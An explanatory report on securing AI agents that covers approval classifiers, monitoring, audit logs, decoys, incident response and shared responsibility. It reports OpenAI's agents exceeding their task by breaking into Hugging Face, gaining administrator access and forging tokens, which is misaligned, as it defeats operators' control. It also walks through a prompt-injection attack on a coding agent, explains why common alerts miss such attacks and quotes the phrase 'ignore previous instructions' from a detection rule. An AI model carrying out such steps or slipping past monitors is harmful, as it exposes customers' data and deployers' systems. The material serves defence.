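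Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a lighter arrangement for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier (here a language model that labels each action as safe or dangerous) replaces most requests for the user's permission. The agent can edit files inside the project without this check because developers can review the edits through version control. This exemption makes sense as long as somebody reads the edits before another program runs them. If the agent writes a script and then tries to run it, the classifier examines the script's contents. The classifier also blocks production releases and changes sent straight to the main branch unless the user has clearly authorised them.

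### What people notice when they approve

Most of these designs leave their hardest decisions to a person. The protection this adds depends on how carefully people check, and the best evidence is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

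The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for these reservations to explain.

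By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in that output can reach it directly. However, it also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was, such as taking a request to tidy up a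 code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. IBM's developers made a similar mistake when they treated a tag as consent to everything.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also give users something meaningful to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

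The shop could therefore leave routine commands to rules and isolation, and ask a person only about actions that are hard to undo or that reach beyond the task, such as a refund, a release or a message to a new recipient. The request should show what the action would do, with details such as the full message, the recipient and where the address came from. Kairos gives its second model similar details, such as whether a value came from a particular file rather than the user's message.

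If nobody is present, the safest default is to refuse any action that needs approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does this when it runs unattended in manual mode, unless the operator has allowed the call in advance.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

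- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does. Meta's examples include an internal coding agent that can read and change production systems. To stay within the rule, it filters everything it reads by author, and a person reviews material that the filter may have excluded by mistake. IBM's GitHub assistant couldn't have used such a filter, because its job was to read strangers' issues.

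The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, before anyone has written a policy. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an annotated reading, mbgsec welcomes the growing popularity of hard boundaries and says that only a few months earlier AI labs and app developers were still claiming that prompt injection could be fixed. Willison, whose earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta had marked untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state as safe. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if a stranger can make it change things. He conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

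Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning. It says developers still need least privilege.

The billing agent has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's spreadsheet, uses invoice data and replies by email. A person should therefore supervise it under the rule. But if its permissions cover only the disputed invoice, and it can reply only to the customer who owns that invoice, it can leak very little. The rule treats it the same as an agent that can read all 480,000 invoices, because the rule depends on whether an agent can access private data, not how much it can access.

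Counting properties within one session can also miss delayed effects. An agent with no network access and no production credentials may appear to lack the third property, even if it writes a file in its sandbox. If the build system runs that file the next day, the change happens outside the session in which the properties were counted.

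## Monitoring activity that comes from a trusted service

A hostile script can do harm without breaking any of the shop's rules. For example, if the billing agent is allowed to read every March invoice, a script can copy another customer's invoice and no enforcement point will block it. The shop then depends on monitoring to detect the attack and on its records to work out what happened.

### Why ordinary alerts stay quiet

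Eykholt and colleagues went unnoticed in their test because their activity came from a trusted service. An attack on the billing agent would avoid most common alerts too.

| Alert | What triggers it | The billing agent under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar address | A request from a new network or country | The request comes from the shop's own sandbox |
| Failed logins | Repeated wrong passwords or invalid tokens | The agent's credentials work the first time |
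| Known malware | A file that matches a catalogue of hostile programs | The model has only just written the script, so no catalogue contains it |
| New type of request | An operation that the account has never used | The script sends the same kind of query as any other complaint |

Cruder attacks are easier to detect than a script that reads one extra invoice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they stole credentials and moved between clusters, the groups of machines that run a company's containers. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, argues that its existing rules cover such behaviour. It matched the rules to the published account afterwards, which is easier than detecting a live attack, but the argument is plausible because few legitimate programs behave this way.

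An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can contact. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. The decision was understandable because agents in such a test are supposed to look for weaknesses. But the agents had gained administrator access to an internal package server the day before, and OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July. No outsider had steered these agents, but any operator could make the same mistake with a trusted service by assuming that a familiar source explains odd behaviour.

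### Five records of one action

To investigate the copied invoice, the shop has to trace it back to the text that led to it. Five records cover the path:

1. The control loop's log contains the text that the model read, including the customer's spreadsheet.
2. The same log contains the model's action, which here is a call to the code interpreter with the full script.
3. The sandbox's operating system records the process that ran the script and the files it opened.
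4. The firewall or proxy records the network request, with its destination and the sandbox that sent it.
5. The cloud provider's audit log records which identity read which invoice.

Operators often lack some of these records because the logging is off by default. According to BeyondTrust, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records by default the creation of an AgentCore code interpreter but not its use. Operators can turn on events for each use, but these record the caller, time and address, not the code. To keep the code, they must set up log delivery for the interpreter. AgentCore's hosted browser has no equivalent log, so AWS keeps no record of what happens inside a browser session.

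Complete logs can themselves expose secrets. The interpreter's log includes each script's output, which in BeyondTrust's test contained the role's credentials. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles this problem in the system that monitors its employees' coding agents. Uber removes secrets from the logs where it can, lets only security staff read the logs, and keeps them for 13 months.

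### Joining the records

An investigator can use the five records together only if their entries are linked, most simply by a shared task identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, has conventions for recording each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, which is one timed step in a trace. All spans in a trace carry the same identifier, which programs pass to one another in an HTTP header called *traceparent*.

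The conventions now also cover MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, but *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists their status as "Development", so details may change. Adoption is incomplete. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that don't yet pass the identifier to one another. To follow one request, engineers have to join the logs of every agent it reached.

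Generated code makes this harder because a script sends the header only if its code includes it, and a hostile script can send another task's identifier. The shop therefore needs to put the identifier where the script can't change it, and the cloud credentials are a good place. When a control loop requests temporary credentials for a role, AWS lets it choose a session name and add session tags, such as the task number and the customer. The session name appears in the CloudTrail entry for every request made with those credentials, and the tags appear in the entry for issuing them. The script can't rename the session unless the role lets it request new credentials. If each agent has its own role, the role identifies the agent and the session name identifies the task.

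*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an audit entry that combines the session, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call and the permission token. With such entries, an investigator could list every call that used a particular token after the agent changed its plan.

The operating system's records don't fit this scheme, because a tool-call identifier is only a label with no connection to the number the system gives a process (*ExecWeave*, 2026). *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. It captures the agent's unencrypted exchanges with the model and the machine's processes, file accesses and connections. It links an action to a model's reply if the process descends from the agent's own, if the action follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if the same filename, address or command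 appears in both.

In one test, the agent had to build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to a trace of 37, and a second model identified the trace as an attack. Tracing increased the running time of three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. The test covered only one attack, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

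This method works best when the agent and its commands share a kernel. If the control loop is outside the sandbox, the script's process doesn't descend from the agent's. Tracing on the host also can't record individual processes inside a microVM, which has its own kernel. The shop would have to trace from inside each microVM, label it with its task number, and send the records out immediately, before hostile code could alter them.

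### What a shared account hides

Suppose the shop is handling 40 complaints at once. Customer A's spreadsheet, in task 7312, contains a planted instruction to copy customer B's invoice. The table compares the records kept when each task has its own sandbox label and credential session with those kept when all tasks share one service account and network address.

| Time | Record | Separate sessions | Shared account |
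|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Text read | Task 7312 reads A's spreadsheet | Task 7312 reads A's spreadsheet |
| 10:02:14 | Model's action | Task 7312 submits a script | Task 7312 submits a script |
| 10:02:14 | Process | Python starts in the sandbox for task 7312 | Python starts in a sandbox |
| 10:02:15 | Network request | The sandbox for task 7312 contacts the invoice database | The agents' shared address contacts the invoice database |
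| 10:02:15 | Cloud audit entry | The billing agent, session 7312, reads B's invoice | The billing agent reads B's invoice |

A shared account makes the attack harder to trace, because the last entry could belong to any of the 40 tasks. It also makes the attack harder to detect, because the entry may not look suspicious. B might have complained too, which would have given the agent a good reason to read B's invoice.

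*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes how different assignments of work can leave identical logs. OpenAI had a similar arrangement before its incident. Many research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so the credential alone couldn't identify the agent behind a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July.

Even a complete trace doesn't prove what caused an action. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) notes that a tool-call log contains events and times but not the dependencies between them. If task 7312 had also read an email and an old note, the trace would show only that the model read all three texts before it wrote the script. An investigator would have to read them to find the instruction, so the shop should keep the full text as well as the filenames.

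### Detecting departures from the task

One simple check is to search the logs for suspicious wording. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* does this every ten minutes. It flags prompts that mention the metadata service or AWS keys, and prompts that combine a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" with a request for secrets. It raises an alert even if the agent refuses, which is useful against attackers who are still practising. But it searches only the caller's prompt, so it would miss an instruction in a file that the agent opens later.

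A monitor can instead compare the agent's actions with its task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a work ticket, and the agent then reads login keys and sends a web request. Each action might be normal in another session, but neither helps to summarise a ticket. At Uber, one model screens every session. A second model, with access to the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies, investigates the suspicious ones.

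*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses fixed rules for the first stage. One kind of rule selects an outgoing transfer if the agent has already read sensitive data. A model then reviews the selected action before it runs. When the model reviewed every action in a set of recorded runs, it detected 81.5% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When it reviewed only the actions selected by the rules, it detected 72.8%, wrongly flagged 5.9% and used less than a third as many tokens.

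The full review caught ten harmful runs that the cheaper version missed. In five of them, the rules had not selected the action that showed the run was harmful. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by element number, without the button's text, so no rule could have been used to identify what the agent was doing.

A third approach compares an agent with its own past behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) applies it to healthcare and procurement agents, whose work is probably regular enough to show a pattern. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a detector that learned what a model's normal output looked like. It performed well at first, but flagged 92% of harmless cases when the inputs varied realistically. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same prompt reduced this to 30%. The shop could similarly keep separate baselines for refunds and invoice complaints,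 but a 30% false-alarm rate would still be far too high. The detector also caught only 60% of the attacks in which the model carried out an instruction without any trace in its output, though the process and cloud records might have revealed the rest.

### One attack in 100,000 runs

Suppose one run in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector always catches it but also flags 1% of harmless runs. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, and the chance that any one alarm is real is

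1 / (1 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.1%.

At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would spend about 83 hours finding one attack. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001% for even half the alarms to be real.

Published measurements are scarce and come mostly from small tests. Li and colleagues compared Uber's detector with three others, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, on tasks modelled on Uber's work. They also tried it on the AgentDojo benchmark. The last column below shows how many false alarms each measured rate would produce in 100,000 harmless runs.

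| Detector and test | Attacks or harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's detector, company tasks | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 | 0 |
| Uber's detector, AgentDojo | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 | About 5,500 |
| LlamaFirewall, company tasks | 8 of 42 | 40 of 260 | About 15,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 66 of 81 | 8 of 68 | About 11,800 |
| Zhang and colleagues, selected actions | 59 of 81 | 4 of 68 | About 5,900 |

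The first row shows no false alarms in 260 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.1% at the 95% confidence level, which would again mean over 1,000 false alarms. Rates measured on small samples also vary a lot. The rules-based system wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe runs in its final test, but 24.2% in an earlier validation set of 33.

The best evidence from real use also comes from Uber, whose system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real problems, 17% to be real but not malicious activity (mostly authorised security tests), and 49% to be false alarms. These proportions are far better than 0.1%, probably because the most common real problem was exposed credentials, which are much more frequent than attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed.

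The shop can reduce false alarms by using joined records to narrow down which runs it checks. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 runs read a stranger's file and then opened another customer's record, and the attack is one of them, a 1% false-alarm rate produces ten false alarms. Requiring two detectors to agree would help just as much if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Uber's false alarms came largely from complicated sessions, such as analysing a large codebase, which could easily trigger both detectors.

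### Decoys

A decoy is a credential, record or tool that no legitimate job needs, so any use of it is suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate how often decoy credentials would expose a thief. If the agent's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, the attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a fraction *β* of stolen decoys, then

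P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

This is 80% with one real credential, four decoys and no misses. It falls towards zero if the attacker can tell which credential works, for example from a configuration file that links it to the database. Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a simple modelling assumption, and tested their decoys on only a small set of scenarios.

Decoy credentials would often miss an attack on the billing agent, because a hostile script can use the agent's existing role. An invented customer with fake invoices would be a better decoy, because a script that copied the whole invoice table would read them too. This decoy would still miss a script that took only customer B's invoices. The shop would also have to exempt jobs that legitimately read the whole table, such as sales reports.

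*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives agents decoy tools with names that suggest administrator access, and treats any call to one as a confirmed prompt injection. Such a call doesn't prove injection, because agents sometimes try unsuitable tools without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did in its package server. It is still a good reason to stop the run. OpenAI is adding decoy tripwires to its own research systems.

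### Responding to an alarm

A script can finish in seconds, so the first response has to be automatic. Uber's monitoring collects logs once an hour, and credentials had often left the company by the time it raised an alert. Uber therefore added a check that blocks prompts containing secrets before they reach the agent. Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were real.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The port sweep in June would probably have ended differently under this rule if it had counted as severe. With a thousand false alarms for each attack, such a rule is practical only if pausing a run causes little disruption.

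The shop should first disconnect the sandbox from the network and pause it. Destroying it immediately would erase the script's files and memory, which investigators may need. The shop also has to stop any jobs that the run started elsewhere, such as a build pipeline, and keep the spreadsheet away from other agents, because the next one to read it might repeat the attack.

Next, the shop should revoke the credentials, because a copy continues to work after the sandbox stops. AWS's temporary credentials can't be cancelled individually, but an operator can block every session of a role that began before a given time. If the tasks share a role, this interrupts work on all 40 complaints. If each task has its own session name, the operator can block task 7312 alone. The shop has to stop the script before revoking the credentials, or the script could fetch new ones from the metadata service.

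Revoking tokens isn't enough if the attacker can make new ones. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. Days later, agents running a different model found the key among files left on the server and used it to create a working token. Only replacing the key would have prevented this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

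Investigators also need evidence the agent couldn't have altered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the integrity of evidence as a separate requirement from the ability to reconstruct what an agent did. Zhang and colleagues meet the integrity requirement with a log outside the agents' environment that agents can add to but can't read or change.

Someone then has to read the log. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Claude also sometimes rejected audit requests from Zhang and colleagues, who counted each rejection as an alarm. An operator should therefore choose and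 test a model for this work before an incident.

Finally, the shop has to undo the script's changes, using the task identifier to find each one. This can be a large job. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. It also began rebuilding the whole cluster. After an attacker has had administrator control, rebuilding is safer than repairing because nobody can be sure of finding every change.

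The shop can delete a false note or restore a file, but it can't take back an invoice that the agent has emailed to a stranger and can only warn the customer. If the account is shared, the shop might have to warn every customer whose invoice the agent read that day.

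## How responsibility is divided between provider, deployer and user

If a shop's billing agent emails a customer's invoice to a stranger, the customer will blame the shop. The shop may blame the cloud provider whose sandbox ran the script, and the provider may reply that the shop chose the agent's permissions. Cloud providers divide security work with their own customers, such as the shop, under a shared-responsibility model. For a virtual machine, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the software that separates customers, while the shop secures its own programs, accounts and data. For a managed database, the provider also patches the database software.

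This works because each side controls its own part. An agent adds parts that neither side fully controls.

| Party | What it decides for an agent | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The isolation boundary, and the default role and network settings | What each job needs |
| Deployer (the shop) | Permissions, tools and permitted destinations | The provider's internal systems, and what code the model writes |
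| User | The task | How the agent carries it out |
| Outsider | Some of the text that the agent reads | The agent's settings |

The provider, deployer and user usually have contracts with one another, but none of them controls text from outsiders. In a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add the developers of models and open-source software to the responsible parties, and conclude that no single party can ensure that an agent is secure.

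### The dispute over defaults

Responsibility for a default setting is hard to assign because the provider chooses it, but it governs something the customer is supposed to manage. When researchers reported that AgentCore and Vertex AI gave generated code broad access, AWS and Google replied that the services were working as intended. AWS at first rewrote its description of Sandbox mode instead of changing how the mode worked.

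The providers reasonably argue that they can't know which permissions a particular job needs, and that tightening a setting may break systems customers already run. They add that customers can decide for themselves if the documentation describes the behaviour. The researchers answer that many customers never make that decision. These customers choose a mode called "Sandbox", or accept the role a starter toolkit creates, and assume the provider has made it safe.

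The providers' argument holds only if the documentation was accurate when the customer chose the setting and the customer could change it. AWS inaccurately advertised complete isolation, and Google's customers couldn't change some of the token permissions on its machines. Both companies later changed their products, so safer behaviour was evidently possible.

*Back to the Future*, a NIST post by two of its identity specialists, supports the researchers' view of how people behave. It says that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

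### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The agencies address their advice on secure defaults to both vendors and operators, so they don't settle who is at fault when a documented default is unsafe. They want agents to stop by default when uncertain and refer the problem to a person.

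A hypothetical example shows how the deployer's share of responsibility differs from the user's. A company gives an agent write access to the files on its computers so that it can install updates. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The employee gave the agent a malicious task, but the company had let the agent use its full permissions for anyone who asked.

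In another example, which resembles IBM's test, a purchasing agent has access to payments, email and contracts, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the requests come from a trusted agent. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. A strict reading would rule out the billing agent, because it handles customers' invoices. But in the same document the agencies also recommend controls for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

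Much of the remaining advice is too general to test. "Robust input validation", for instance, has no pass mark. The agencies recommend sandboxing but don't specify whether a container is enough or generated code needs a microVM. They also ask for the minimum permissions a task requires, which the shop can test only after it has defined the task. Other recommendations are definite enough for the shop to write its own tests:

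| Recommendation | A test the shop could run |
|---|---|
| Refuse any agent or key that is not in a trusted registry | Send a request with an unregistered key |
| Check authorisation at every request | Withdraw a permission during a job, then see whether the next request fails |
| Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends | Reuse a credential after the job |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Try to change a log entry from inside the sandbox |
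| Prevent agents from changing their own privileges | Run a script that asks for a wider role |

Passing these tests would show that the controls work, but not that the permissions are narrow enough.

### What NIST has and hasn't finished

NIST's work on agents was still at an early stage at the end of 2026. An executive order of 29 September required US government departments to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so some of NIST's recent titles use SI for the same systems.

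In January, NIST (2026) asked developers, deployers and researchers for evidence on agent security in general, to inform voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, includes open questions about whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November, NIST had published a summary of the responses but was still collecting comments to help it draft a project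 description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

*Back to the Future* recommends existing standards such as proof of possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This would help if the billing agent's token leaked in a log. It wouldn't stop a hostile script in the same environment as the key, because the script could use both the token and the key. The post also warns against relying on people to approve each access request, and says that an agent able to ask its user questions might ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user.

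The control overlays come closest to a checklist. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline NIST dated January, lists a planned overview and four further volumes, the last on agents. NIST intended to release the first two as drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the January outline, for predictive AI, and described the agent overlays as proposed use cases.

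In October, NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, published ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. They include single-use infrastructure and lists of permitted network destinations. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They count planted text as an instruction, so the definition would exclude an attack on the billing agent. It would presumably cover OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The distinction helps in finding causes, but a responder may not know at first which kind of incident has occurred.

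In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the recommended practices cover monitoring of the model, its software, the host and the network, but not of identities and tokens. A company that rents an agent may have little access to those four layers, but its own cloud audit logs record what each identity did.

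### Advice and binding rules

All of this is advice. The Five Eyes guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general information and that the Australian government and the other agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the October practices as voluntary. However, US federal agencies must select controls from SP 800-53 for most of their systems, so a finished overlay could matter more inside government than outside it.

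The shop's binding duties come mainly from data-protection law and its contracts, which make it answerable for customers' data but generally leave the choice of technical controls to the shop. Forough and colleagues list alignment with two EU laws, the AI Act and DORA (which covers financial firms' resilience to IT failures), as an open problem for confidential computing.

### Checking the provider's side

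The shop can test its own permissions but can't inspect the provider's machines. Confidential computing reduces how much it has to take on trust. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the provider's software can't read it, and attestation proves to the shop which code the machine loaded. An ordinary sandbox doesn't protect the code and its data this way, because it is designed to protect the host from the code.

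Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, apply this to agents in a prototype called Omega. They assume an attacker controls the provider's host software, network and storage, but they trust the processor and the confidential GPU that runs the model. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing).

Starting a confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 per host. Omega therefore puts many agents in one machine, with three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most, the software that manages agents and applies policies comes next, and the agents and models have the least. Attestation then works as follows:

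1. The processor takes a measurement (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the monitor. The monitor measures the software that loads after it, and stops if anything differs from the expected value.
2. The user sends a random number. Omega returns a signed report from the processor that includes the number, which proves that the report is new, along with a report on the GPU.
3. The user compares the measurements with the expected ones and agrees an encryption key with Omega.
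4. The user sends a task and a policy. Omega returns the result with a shorter report, which adds measurements of the task, policy and result to stored ones for the agent and model.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can reuse most of these results, so each task adds only about 0.2 seconds to attest its input and output. On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega was 5–20% faster per step than running each agent in its own confidential machine. It was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers. These comparisons exclude measurement time.

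Bodea and colleagues tested Omega without the measured start-up and without the separation between privilege levels, which the prototype didn't yet include. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to running time. The results therefore give a fair idea of Omega's speed but don't show whether a hostile agent could break out of its privilege level. A computer-checked proof covers the attestation protocol, assuming the hardware's reports are correct.

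The overhead is small compared with that of cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of those methods at 100 to 10,000 times. They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. These figures are not limited to agents.

### The right code and the wrong instructions

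If the shop ran the billing agent on Omega, the measurements of the program, model and policy would match whether or not a customer's spreadsheet contained planted instructions. Omega also measures the task, but a match proves only that nobody altered the task's text in transit.

Attestation helps even less with generated code. The verifier needs an expected measurement to compare with, and a script the model has just written doesn't have one. Recording the script's fingerprint could later prove which script ran, but wouldn't help the shop decide whether to run it. Attestation has a similar limitation with models. Bodea and colleagues list it as their defence against backdoored models, and it would detect a substituted model, but not a backdoor already in the developer's own model, because the measurement would match.

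Omega's policies address steered agents by limiting which tools an agent may call and which values it may pass to them. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack with simulated tools. Depending on the kind of attack, 90–100% of attempts succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them, but the team had written each policy for a known attack. In one case, planted text told the agent to add 1,000 to a bank transfer. The agent was allowed to make transfers, so the defence was to ask the user for confirmation. The reported 0% therefore depends on the user noticing the wrong amount, and the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Attacks also disrupted the agents' work even when policies were in place. The best model made the right tool call for 99% of prompts normally, 71.2% under attack and 81% under attack with policies.

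Attestation is more useful for the controls around the agent. The shop can use it to confirm that the policy checker and the logging software are the versions its engineers reviewed, even though the provider owns the machine. Forough and colleagues caution that protecting one component doesn't protect the memory stores and tools connected to it, and they found no established system that covers a whole agent.

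It also wouldn't have exposed the gap in AgentCore's Sandbox mode, because the service was running the code AWS intended, including the open name lookups. The shop can look for such gaps without special hardware by running a harmless script in its sandbox. The script should try to look up an outside name, contact the metadata service and read a record it shouldn't be able to access. The shop should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the service, since an update can change a default.

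## One agent's defences assembled and traced through an attack

Suppose the shop's coding agent fixes bugs that customers report on a public issue page. The code is private, and the shop has 200 repositories. The shop's figures here and below are invented, but attacks like the one traced here do happen. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) sorted text that people had hidden on GitHub for AI agents to read. It classed 43 examples as attacks, and 44% of those tried to steal the agent's secrets. Some of the attacks look like the work of security researchers.

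### The parts of the design

The design combines controls from the earlier sections. A normal job runs as follows:

1. An employee chooses an issue. The control loop, which runs outside the sandbox, records the issue and its repository as the task before the model reads the customer's text.
2. The credential broker gives the repository gateway a token that can read only that repository and expires after 15 minutes. The gateway uses it to make a separate copy of the repository for this task.
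3. A new microVM starts as the task's environment. It can read and change the gateway's copy, but it holds no credentials.
4. The model reads the issue and writes code, and the control loop sends the code to the microVM to run. An outbound proxy lets the microVM contact only the gateway and the shop's package mirror.
5. When the agent finishes, the policy check examines the changed files. It holds changes to protected files, such as build scripts, for approval. The gateway then proposes the patch to the repository recorded in step 1, and a developer reviews it.
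6. The host destroys the microVM. Every part outside it has meanwhile sent records to a separate log store, marked with the task's number.

The shop has to trust the broker, gateway, proxy, policy check and log store, the hypervisor and kernel beneath them, and the people who configure the system and review patches. It doesn't have to trust the issue, the model, the generated code or anything that comes out of the microVM. The control loop's program must work correctly, but it should hold no repository credentials, because the model writes the requests it sends.

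The closest published design is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in a project's automated pipelines. The agent has read-only access, and separate jobs make its proposed changes after it finishes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the components this design relies on, including the virtual machine's kernel, the container software and three privileged containers. It warns that if this lowest layer fails, the guarantees of the layers above it may not hold.

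### The attack on an ordinary deployment

Now suppose the shop runs the agent like an ordinary internal service, much as IBM's testers found with a real assistant. All jobs share one container with open internet access. Its service account can read and change all 200 repositories, using a token that lasts 12 hours and is visible to any code in the container. An attacker posts an issue with hidden instructions:

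1. The model follows the instructions and writes a hostile script. The attacker now has code running inside the shop's network.
2. The script finds the token, which gives the attacker access to all 200 repositories.
3. The script sends the code and the token to an outside server. The attacker can keep using the token from another computer for up to 12 hours, even if the shop stops the agent.
4. The script changes a build script, which will later run with the keys for publishing the shop's software.
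5. The script leaves a file of instructions in the container for the next job to read.
6. The audit log shows the agent's account reading and changing repositories, as it does every day.

Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps on real products. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue on a public repository could make a GitHub Agentic Workflows agent reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. Separating the agent from the jobs with write access did not prevent the leak, because the agent could read the private repositories and its output was public.

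Novee Security used public GitHub issues to attack workflows built on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. In the OpenAI workflow, planted instructions persisted from one run to the next. The vendors have released fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories.

### The same issue with every layer in place

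| What the attacker tries | What limits it | What the attacker still gains |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the model | Training and input filters, which sometimes fail | Code running in one microVM |
| Stealing a credential | The broker keeps tokens outside the microVM | Nothing |
| Reading other code | The gateway's copy contains one repository | Access to one repository instead of 200 |
| Sending code out | The proxy refuses outside destinations | Whatever fits in the patch or in requests to the package mirror |
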